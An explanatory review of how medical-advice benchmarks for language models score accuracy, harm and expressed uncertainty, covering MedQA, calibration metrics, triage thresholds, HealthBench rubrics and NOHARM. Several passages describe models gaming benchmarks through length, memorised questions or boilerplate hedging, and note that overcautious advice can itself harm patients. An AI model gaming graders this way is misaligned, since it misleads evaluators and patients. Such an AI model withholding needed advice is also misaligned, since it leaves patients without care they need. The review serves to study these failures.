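# Accuracy, safety and expressed uncertainty in medical advice from language models: how benchmarks measure them and how they trade off

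## How accuracy, harm and expressed uncertainty are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to answer questions in ordinary language. People ask these chatbots what is causing a symptom, what a laboratory result means and whether to see a doctor, and many doctors use similar tools to look up research or think through a diagnosis. Researchers who assess the advice look mainly at three properties. Accuracy is whether the advice is correct. Harm is what would happen to a patient who followed it. Expressed uncertainty is any sign of doubt that the user can see. A model that is right about almost everything may still seriously harm patients in the few cases it gets wrong, especially if it sounds just as sure in those cases as in the rest.

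OpenAI reports in its June 2026 announcement, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. These include questions about insurance paperwork and habit-building as well as chest pain, so the number of people a bad answer could harm is smaller. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the previous 30 days because of AI advice, which it projects to about 14 million US adults. The survey can't establish how many of those visits were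 necessary.

Many doctors use AI too, though much of that use is for paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) Some 39% use it to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% use it to help with diagnosis.

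### Accuracy and the exam-style tests

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Researchers compare models on this measure using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Medical exams supply many questions with agreed answers, and two benchmarks based on them have dominated the field. MedQA draws on the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks about diagnosis or management, with four options, and the standard test set has 1,273 questions. MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance exams, has over 194,000 questions and mostly tests single facts.

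One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old woman with chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease that affects a chloride transporter. The task is to choose the true statement about a likely vitamin deficiency. A model has to identify the disease as cystic fibrosis, link it to poor absorption of certain vitamins, including vitamin K, and pick the option that describes slow blood clotting.

Leading models now score near the maximum on this test. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), and it answered 1,233 of the 1,273 questions correctly (96.86%). Vals AI, a firm that runs public tests of AI models, had last updated its *MedQA* leaderboard six months earlier. The firm had stopped testing new releases on MedQA because almost all of them scored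 over 95%.

It is less clear whether models have saturated MedMCQA. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, measured 91.1% accuracy for GPT-5 on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on a different sample of 1,000 questions and found a best score of 83.8%, against 90% for human experts. Both results can be correct, because the samples and the models differ.

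High exam scores also depend on the format. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a third exam set without the answer options, and had another model judge the free-text replies against the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that fall is probably because some questions have more than one good answer once the options are removed. For example, night blindness, from a lack of vitamin A, would be as good an answer to the cystic fibrosis question as slow clotting, but it would not match the key. Still, a drop of 31 points is large, and patients' questions do not come with answer options.

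Models may also have memorized the questions, which have been public for years. In the same study, the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions when shown only the answer options. Every model scored higher on the questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points on average. But for every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly and could not reconstruct, so familiarity does not account for most of the score.

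Some newer benchmarks drop the multiple-choice format. In OpenAI's HealthBench, models reply to realistic health conversations, and a human or machine grader checks each reply against a list of criteria, each worth points, that physicians wrote for that case. Few studies have yet examined models in clinical use. Of the 78 studies reviewed in *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), nine took place in real clinical use.

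### Harm, by omission and by commission

Every wrong answer counts equally in an accuracy score, so confusing two harmless rashes lowers the score as much as missing meningitis. To measure harm, physicians have to judge what would happen to a patient who followed the advice, and they look for two kinds of error.

An omission error is a failure to recommend something the patient needed. For example, a man with crushing chest pain asks about heartburn remedies and gets a sensible list of them, but isn't told to call an ambulance. A commission error is a recommendation that would hurt the patient. If a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about back pain and the model suggests ibuprofen, that raises her risk of serious bleeding. Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the answer may be true, so a grader has to know what the answer should have included. One answer can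 contain both errors, as when a model recommends the wrong drug in place of the right one.

Graders then rate the severity of each error, on a scale that might run from passing discomfort to permanent injury or death. Severity depends as much on the case as on the advice. For example, forgetting to mention a follow-up appointment is trivial after a cold but may be grave after a suspicious scan. Researchers can then count only the severe errors, or weight errors by severity, so two models with equal accuracy can receive very different harm scores. NOHARM, a benchmark of medical recommendations, counts omissions and commissions in this way. All such ratings are hypothetical because they assume that the patient does what the answer recommends, whereas a real patient may call a relative or ignore the answer.

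Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case requires, such as telling someone with early sepsis to book an appointment next week. It is a kind of omission and can be fatal. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the case requires, such as sending someone with a tension headache to the emergency department. Its harms are smaller and easier to overlook. They include a wasted night, a bill, unnecessary tests and a longer queue for everybody else.

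Authors use different denominators when they report these errors as percentages. If 20 of 1,000 patients have an emergency and 10 of those emergencies are missed, the under-triage rate is 1% of all patients but 50% of emergencies. The second figure is usually more informative, and a low overall error rate can hide it.

### Four ways of showing doubt

A model can express uncertainty by stating its confidence as a number, hedging, asking a clarifying question or abstaining, and each requires a different kind of measurement.

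Uncertainty is easiest to score when the model states it as a number. Boie and colleagues gave a model an exam question, then sent back the question and the model's answer, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and divided that score by 100 to get a probability. Their prompt confusingly asks the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 means "definitely certain". A model that took "uncertainty" literally would have reversed its scores, but the calibration results are far too good for that to have happened often.

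Patients mostly see uncertainty expressed in words, such as "this is probably a virus" or "a fracture is possible". Using these phrases in calculations requires assigning a probability to words like "probably", and readers disagree about what that probability is.

A model that asks a clarifying question ("Is your neck stiff?") expresses doubt that more information could remove. Exam-style tests give it no chance to ask, because, as Freyer and colleagues point out, they assume that the question already contains enough information to choose an answer. A model can ask in an open conversation, and not seeking needed context is one of the failures that OpenAI's physician reviewers look for.

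Abstention is declining to answer because of doubt about the answer, whereas refusal is declining because the request looks improper or too risky. The user may see much the same sentence in both cases. Freyer and colleagues marked refusals as wrong answers, a rule under which guessing instead of declining can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

When a model states its confidence as a number, researchers can compare it with how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if the two agree, so that about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. Freyer and colleagues tested decision models, which, unlike chatbots, choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. When a model called JEV gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90%, the average probability was 98.2% and the answers were right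 98.3% of the time. For another model, Solar Decide, the average was almost the same, 97.9%, but only 89.2% of the answers were right, so a user could not have told from the probabilities alone which model's confidence to trust.

The commonest summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

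ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the total number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. Take ten invented answers in three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.20, where zero would be perfect. The six models that Boie and colleagues tested ranged from 0.06 to 0.127 on MedMCQA. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so the underconfidence at 40% adds to the error instead of cancelling some of the overconfidence above it.

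A model that is right every time and always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no errors. An ECE of 0.10 therefore does not imply confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write.

ECE has two further weaknesses. Its value depends on how the answers are binned, and Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, warn that it can rank models wrongly for this reason. In the table, merging the 75% and 40% rows into one bin lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 without changing any answer. ECE also doesn't measure how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Six of the ten answers were right, so a model that stated 60% for every answer would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone find the four errors.

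The Brier score avoids the bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is again better. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes add the most: the one wrong answer at 95% adds 0.95², or about 0.90, while each right answer at 95% adds only 0.0025. The ten answers in the table add up to 2.68, which gives a Brier score of 0.268. Stating 50% every time, which expresses no confidence either way, would have scored better, at 0.25. The constant 60% would have scored 0.24, which is still poor, although ECE does not penalize it.

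### When to escalate and when to answer

A probability becomes advice only when somebody draws a line. Where the line belongs depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost.

Suppose that a missed emergency costs 7 units, a false alarm costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the patient is in danger. Keeping the patient at home then costs 7p on average. Sending the patient to emergency care costs 1 − p, the chance that the trip was for nothing. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

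1 − p < 7p, that is, when p > 1/8.

In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. The ratio of 7 between those harms is invented. With a ratio of 99 instead, the rule would be to escalate at any probability above 1%.

At a probability of exactly 1/8, seven of every eight patients the rule sends in turn out to be fine even when the rule is working as intended, so good judgement can produce a lot of over-triage. The best advice can also go against the most likely diagnosis. If a model gives a strained muscle an 80% probability and a heart attack 20%, it should answer "strained muscle" in an exam but still tell the patient to go to hospital now.

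A similar calculation settles when to answer at all. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k and abstaining scores 0. With confidence c, answering earns c − k(1 − c) on average. This is above zero when

c > k/(1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns (k = 1), the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. If it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. If wrong answers lose nothing, as on the usual exam benchmarks, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

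Some human exams do set a penalty for wrong answers. On the MIR, the Spanish exam for entry to specialist training, a candidate breaks even at 25% confidence, which implies k = 1/3. A penalty that small gives a reasonably good model no reason to abstain. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports that when four open models sat twelve years of MIR exams under the official scoring, even their least confident answers were right more than a quarter of the time, so none of them could have gained by abstaining.

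A stricter cutoff withholds more correct answers. JEV answered 1,124 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly and 149 wrongly. If it had answered only when its probability was at least 90%, it would have kept 877 answers, 15 of them wrong, according to Freyer and colleagues' figures. The error rate would have dropped from 11.7% to 1.7%. But 262 of the 396 withheld answers were right and 134 were wrong, so the cutoff would have removed about two right answers for each wrong one. By the scoring rule above, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good, which is often the case in medicine.

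Scoring abstention at zero treats a non-answer as harmless. That may be nearly true for an idle question about vitamins, but when someone is having a stroke, replying "I can't say" without advising them to call for help is an omission error, and the 7-to-1 calculation applies instead.

### One model, three thresholds

Imagine 100 patients who describe their symptoms to the same model. Twenty of them have an emergency. The model gives each patient a probability of danger, and it is perfectly calibrated:

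- 10 patients get 90%, and 9 of them have an emergency
- 20 patients get 35%, and 7 have an emergency
- 30 patients get 10%, and 3 have an emergency
- 40 patients get 2.5%, and 1 has an emergency

The developer now tries three thresholds for sending a patient to emergency care. In the penalty column, a miss counts as 7 and a false alarm as 1.

| Escalate above | Patients sent in | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Correct decisions | Cost |
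|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 88 | 78 |
| 1/8 | 30 | 4 | 14 | 82 | 42 |
| 1/20 | 60 | 1 | 41 | 58 | 48 |

The model's medical knowledge is the same in all three rows, but under-triage falls from 55% to 20% to 5% of the 20 emergencies, while over-triage rises from about 1% to 18% to 51% of the other 80 patients. The threshold of 1/8 has the lowest cost, as the derivation predicts. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the threshold of 1/2, which gives the most correct decisions, 88 out of 100, but is the most dangerous of the three because it misses more than half of the emergencies.

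By moving from one row to another, the developer accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, or the reverse. A better model improves the trade-off itself. Suppose a new model separates the same 100 patients more sharply, giving 25 of them a 72% chance of being an emergency (18 are) and the other 75 a chance of just under 3% (2 are). With the threshold at 1/8, it misses 2 emergencies and raises 7 false alarms, for a weighted total of 21 when each miss counts as seven false alarms. The old model cannot match that total at any threshold.

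If the new model had instead missed 2 emergencies and raised 32 false alarms, its developer could truthfully announce that missed emergencies had halved, from 4 to 2. But the old model could have achieved the same result by sending in any 20 of the 30 patients in its 10% group, in addition to the 30 patients it already sent in. On average, this would catch 2 more emergencies and add 18 false alarms, so the new model would be more cautious than the old one but no better at telling which patients had emergencies.

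Researchers can compare models without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The old model scores 0.875 whichever row of the table its developer picks, and the sharper one scores 0.906. Freyer and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well their decision models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, and got values from 0.766 to 0.901.

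Poor calibration can cause harm even when a model sorts patients well. Suppose the old model reported a third of each true probability. The order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would now give the 35% group a probability of just under 12%. That is below the 1/8 threshold, so those 20 patients would stay at home and the misses would rise from 4 to 11. This fault is easier to fix than poor sorting, because multiplying the reported probabilities by three corrects them.

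A chatbot has no visible setting for its threshold for advising people to seek care. The threshold is implicit in the model's training and its developer's instructions, and a line such as "when in doubt, tell the user to see a doctor" can shift it. A typical benchmark run therefore measures each model's misses and false alarms at only one threshold and doesn't show how they would change at others. If model A has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than model B on the same cases, A is better on those cases, because shifting B's threshold to reduce its false alarms would increase its misses. If A has fewer misses but more false alarms, these results alone can't show whether A has more medical knowledge or just a lower threshold.

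## The view that better models improve on all three at once

A model that triages patients more accurately can reduce both missed emergencies and false alarms. OpenAI thinks its models are improving in roughly this way, and on much more than triage. In June 2026 the company described progress in health as models giving accurate, understandable answers, recognising when they need more context, explaining uncertainty "without overstating confidence" and helping people understand when to seek care.

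Accuracy, safety and the ability to express uncertainty might well improve together, because they draw on the same medical knowledge. A model with more knowledge of meningitis will identify it correctly more often. That knowledge includes the fact that a stiff neck makes a headache an emergency, so if a patient hasn't mentioned their neck, the model's reply can include a question about it. On this view, developers don't have to choose between the three.

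Testing this view requires a benchmark that scores accuracy, safety and expressed uncertainty in the same answer. OpenAI released one, HealthBench, in 2025, and in April 2026 added HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. Both grade answers using rubrics, which are lists of criteria written by physicians.

### How a rubric produces a score

Each criterion describes something an answer might do and carries between −10 and +10 points. Helpful things earn points, and harmful or wrong things lose them. The model under test answers without seeing the rubric. A second model, the grader, then decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, with no half marks. A program adds up the points for the criteria that the answer met and divides by the most it could have earned:

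score = points from criteria met / sum of all positive points

Suppose a parent writes that a five-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.4 °C, and asks how much paracetamol to give. A fever at that age needs urgent assessment, because a baby can have a serious infection and still look fairly well. An invented model replies: "It's frightening when such a small baby has a fever. At this age it can mean a serious infection even if she looks well, and nobody can tell the cause without examining her. Is she feeding as usual? Keep her lightly dressed, and ring your doctor in the morning if the fever hasn't gone." An invented rubric might grade it like this:

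| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to emergency care now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean serious infection | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Says that the cause is unknown without an examination | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks about feeding or other missing details | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Acknowledges the parent's worry | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Gives a paracetamol dose and nothing else | −8 | No | 0 |

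The answer earns 20 of 30 possible points, or 67%. The rubric covers medical facts, escalation and two ways of expressing uncertainty, which is what OpenAI means by measuring them together.

Rubrics favour long answers because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (a report on the model's safety and abilities), describes a correction for this on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Answers from GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 2,775 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 40.7 to 38.4.

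### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI's most direct test of the view also used GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released to all ChatGPT users, including free users, in May 2026. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 answers in all.

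The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. Its highest rating in any category was 89.9%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. The panel also found that the new model less often missed a red flag (a sign of possible danger) or a need for referral, and less often failed to ask for needed context. In this one study, with human judges, a newer model therefore did better on accuracy, on a dangerous kind of omission and on one way of showing doubt. However, the physicians' replies were written, and doctors normally learn about a patient by talking to and examining them.

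OpenAI also runs automated monitors on real ChatGPT conversations about health. Over two months, the share of answers in which the monitors flagged at least one factuality issue fell by 71%. This is a relative figure, so the share could have fallen from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%. A monitor for factual errors is also likely to miss omissions.

Benchmark scores have risen too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, the same models scored 0.0, 31.6 and 46.2. The August 2026 system card reports length-corrected scores for the models in ordinary ChatGPT use, which are not comparable with the older figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users, scored 55.0 on HealthBench, up from 51.4, and 31.4 on HealthBench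 Hard, up from 22.9. It also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

Before the length correction, the HealthBench score rose only from 50.9 to 52.1, so about two thirds of the 3.6-point gain came from shorter answers. Shorter answers may well be better for patients, but they are not evidence of greater medical knowledge.

In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as its frontier models on a combined set of health evaluations that included HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Professional alone, however, the system card lists a score of 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, well below the 48.1 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in April. The score is also below the physicians' 43.7, even though the June panel preferred the model's answers to physicians' answers. Different settings may explain some of the gap with GPT-5.4.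 The two comparisons with physicians also used different questions, because the June test drew on representative conversations and HealthBench Professional concentrates on hard ones.

### HealthBench Professional and its scores

HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, each a conversation between a clinician and a model in which the model under test writes the next reply. The cases cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 60 is therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

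The physicians who set the baseline of 43.7 had unlimited time and could search the web. The table gives the highest score OpenAI reported for each company's models in April and in September, when it published *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Developer | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 48.1 | GPT-6 Astra: 63.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 47.0 | Claude Fable 5: 60.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 43.8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 52.1 |

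The September scores are the best at any effort setting, which may account for part of the rise. The newest model also doesn't always score highest. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, below its predecessor Fable 5, in a run where an older model, Claude Opus 5, answered instead whenever Anthropic's safeguards blocked a response.

The table also leaves out a higher April result. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that can search the medical literature. That is 11 points more than it scored on its own, while the upgrade from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had added about 2 points. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the 11 points comes from the product and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. Before launch, doctors also tried the product in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated all but about 28 of the answers (99.6%) safe and accurate.

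### An outside check on whether the three rise together

An overall score can rise while one part of it falls, so testing this view requires evidence about each part. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), an open evaluation project, did its own runs of HealthBench Professional, eight per case, and sorted the criteria by what they assess. The table shows the percentage of criteria, weighted by points, that the project's ten highest-ranked models passed. "Asking" covers gathering missing information and clarifying the question.

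| Model | Accuracy | Safety | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.6 | 81.7 | 74.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.1 | 80.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.0 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.5 | 59.4 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
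| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.1 | 64.8 | 57.3 |

Models that score higher on one of the three measures tend to score higher on the other two. Across the ten models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.94 with safety and 0.93 with asking, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's view from outside the company, but the same grader scored all three measures, so a bias toward a model's style could raise all of that model's scores.

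Still, a model's accuracy doesn't determine how well it does on safety or expressed uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are almost level on accuracy but 7 points apart on safety. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is slightly more accurate than Qwen3.8 Max but clearly less safe. Of the eight kinds of criteria, seven of the ten models did worst on asking.

The project also sorted whole cases by the main skill they require, and the differences between these groups are larger. The median score was 69.1 on cases about patient communication and 48.8 on cases about safety and ethics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 61.4 on communication and 21.0 on safety and ethics. The communication figure is based on few cases, at most 32.

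One of OpenAI's safety results got worse while its health scores rose. In simulated conversations about self-harm, where the user pushes the model towards bad answers, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies significantly more often than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users and said it would investigate the mismatch. *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi's review of an earlier system card, likewise reports slightly better HealthBench scores and no improvement on the mental-health measures. These tests count policy violations, which are only a rough guide to harm, but the results give some reason to doubt that every kind of safety improves with medical knowledge.

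### The developer as examiner

OpenAI built HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, recruits the physicians who write the rubrics, supplies the grader and publishes most of the scores. It also gives its models "dedicated training" for health conversations, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). By June, physicians in OpenAI's network had reviewed more than 700,000 model answers, and the company says it uses their feedback to inform ChatGPT's responses and to write rubrics. Models could therefore learn what these physicians prefer, which would raise their scores faster than their usefulness to patients.

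OpenAI has some good replies. The benchmark and its data are open, so others can inspect them and run the tests. The company also points to outside evaluations, including Stanford's MedHELM, on which its models rank at the top. Rival developers' models have improved on HealthBench Professional too. Anthropic's best score rose by about 14 points between April and September, close to OpenAI's 15. Training on OpenAI's private feedback can't explain Anthropic's gain, though rivals could have trained on the public cases. The red teaming may even have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, if doctors looked mainly for weaknesses in its own models.

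*InclusionMed* reports results that partly support each side. When the project ran HealthBench Professional on ten models, GPT-6 Astra came first in all six of the medical specialties that the project names, so OpenAI's lead does not depend on OpenAI running the test. But Astra came seventh of the ten on PhysicianBench, in which a model works through 100 cases in a simulated electronic health record, looking up data, placing orders and writing notes. Astra completed 46% of the cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%.

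A home advantage would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in skill, because writing a good reply and working through a patient record are different tasks. Trouble with the record software doesn't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-6 Astra failed only 1.9% of the checks on retrieving data, the joint lowest rate, but 14.9% of those on clinical reasoning, against 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Either way, the model that ranks first on HealthBench Professional isn't necessarily the best at clinical work in general.

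HealthBench has become less useful for ranking models. *InclusionMed* ran it on eight models of very different strength but excluded it because the models' scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. Scores on HealthBench Consensus, a subset that uses only criteria on which several physicians had agreed, are already close to the maximum. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 94.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5.

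### When good manners outweigh a missed emergency

The invented answer about the feverish baby scored 67%, even though its advice to wait until morning could kill the baby. If another model replied only, "Take her to the emergency department now," it would meet one criterion and get 10 of 30 points, or 33%. The dangerous answer scores twice as high because it earns points for explanation, sympathy and expressed doubt.

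If the physicians who write the rubric add a criterion that takes away 10 points for advice to wait, the dangerous answer falls to 10 out of 30. But that only produces a tie, and −10 is the lowest value a criterion can have. To break the tie, the physicians would have to penalize the same mistake under several criteria or give fewer points for everything else.

Other benchmarks combine criteria differently. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10.

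A cut-off like that discourages thin answers, but it would make the scoring worse in the baby's case. The short reply meets one of the five positive criteria and would get no credit, while the dangerous reply meets four and would keep its credit. PhysicianBench passes a case only if the model passes every check, so good communication can't make up for an omission, but a trivial slip fails the case just as a lethal one does. NOHARM counts harmful errors separately.

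A simpler remedy is to publish the safety criteria as a separate score, as *InclusionMed* did. A high average can hide a serious weakness in one area, and independent researchers who tested ChatGPT Health on triage cases found that it missed emergencies.

### Where physicians disagree

Rubric scores also depend on physicians agreeing about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 answer-criterion pairs.

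That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions. The physicians said yes 77% of the time. If two of them had answered at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), and the real figure is only about a third lower.

Differences between individual physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians are not the cause of the disagreement. Differences between criteria explain 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't show how often physicians would judge the same case differently a second time.

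Borgohain and Mariathas then compared conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, using labels that physicians had assigned separately. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was ambiguous but no information was missing. They split on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out details or phrased the question unclearly. Missing or unclear information multiplied the odds of a split (splits divided by agreements) by 2.55, while medical ambiguity multiplied them by 1.01.

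The effect may arise partly because models give more borderline answers when details are missing, and physicians disagree most about borderline answers. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

This problem also affects HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, which reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' judgments. Macro F1 measures how well a grader identifies both the criteria that physicians marked as met and those they marked as unmet, giving the two groups equal weight. Perfect agreement would score 1, and marking everything as met would score about 0.44. Scores between physicians range from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a single physician, but easy cases dominate the average, and its performance on the cases that divide physicians is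 not known. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of judgments, but a consistent bias, such as scoring confident prose too highly, would still distort the results.

For expressed uncertainty, these findings suggest that rubrics can grade some kinds of doubt more reliably than others, so a higher score for hedging is easier to trust than a higher score for asking questions. Physicians mostly agree on whether an answer has dealt well with a question that medicine hasn't settled. They agree less when the user has left something out, perhaps because one physician wants the model to ask first and another wants provisional advice straight away. The same difference appears across HealthBench's themes, where physicians disagree on 19.2% of cases about hedging, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about seeking context.

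Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling the information gaps in the test conversations, which should make grading more consistent. But filling every gap would also remove the cases that test whether a model asks for missing information it needs. Benchmark designers could instead keep the gaps and have physicians agree beforehand, for each case, on whether the model should ask or answer.

Even with perfect agreement, a rubric can reward a statement of uncertainty without measuring whether it matches the model's accuracy. The criterion in the baby's case gives 5 points for saying that the cause is unknown without an examination. A model that learns to say this in every answer about a fever will earn the points whether its best guess is right 90% of the time or 40%.

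## The view that harm must be counted separately from accuracy

The invented reply about the feverish baby earned 67% of its rubric's points, though its advice could have killed her. Physicians and data scientists at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions created NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark meant to keep average scores from hiding such errors.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, accept that safe advice requires accuracy but argue that accuracy isn't enough. Patients' safety also depends on a model's "failure profile", meaning how often it makes harmful errors, what kind they are and how severe the harm could be. Greater accuracy can make the remaining errors more dangerous, because a doctor who has read many good answers is likely to check the next one less carefully.

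They also argue that too much caution can harm patients. Some older safety tests check that models refuse openly dangerous requests. A model can do well on those by holding back, even though this hurts a patient who needs treatment. Wu and colleagues therefore scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. In the 2026 version of the benchmark, this adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any language model tested.

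### How the benchmark works

NOHARM draws its cases from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the medical record alone. Of 16,399 such exchanges at Stanford Health Care, 4,356 were recent and had a reply. Three physicians sampled these and picked 149 that were detailed and clinically significant, then changed details such as ages and laboratory values to protect patients' identities. Specialists reviewed the candidates, and a single objection was enough to exclude a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Unlike exam questions, they keep some of the distracting details and missing information of the original messages.

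To list the good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, the researchers asked eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, for suggestions and got 17,278. A physician merged the duplicates with the help of two models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action without seeing each other's judgments, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

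A rating on the nine-point scale shows both whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms and how bad a mistake about the action would be. The mistake is worse the further the rating is from 5.

| Rating | The action is | The error would be | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | appropriate | leaving it out | severe |
| 8 | appropriate | leaving it out | moderate |
| 7 | appropriate | leaving it out | mild |
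| 4 to 6 | of uncertain value | none | none |
| 3 | inappropriate | recommending it | mild |
| 2 | inappropriate | recommending it | moderate |
| 1 | inappropriate | recommending it | severe |

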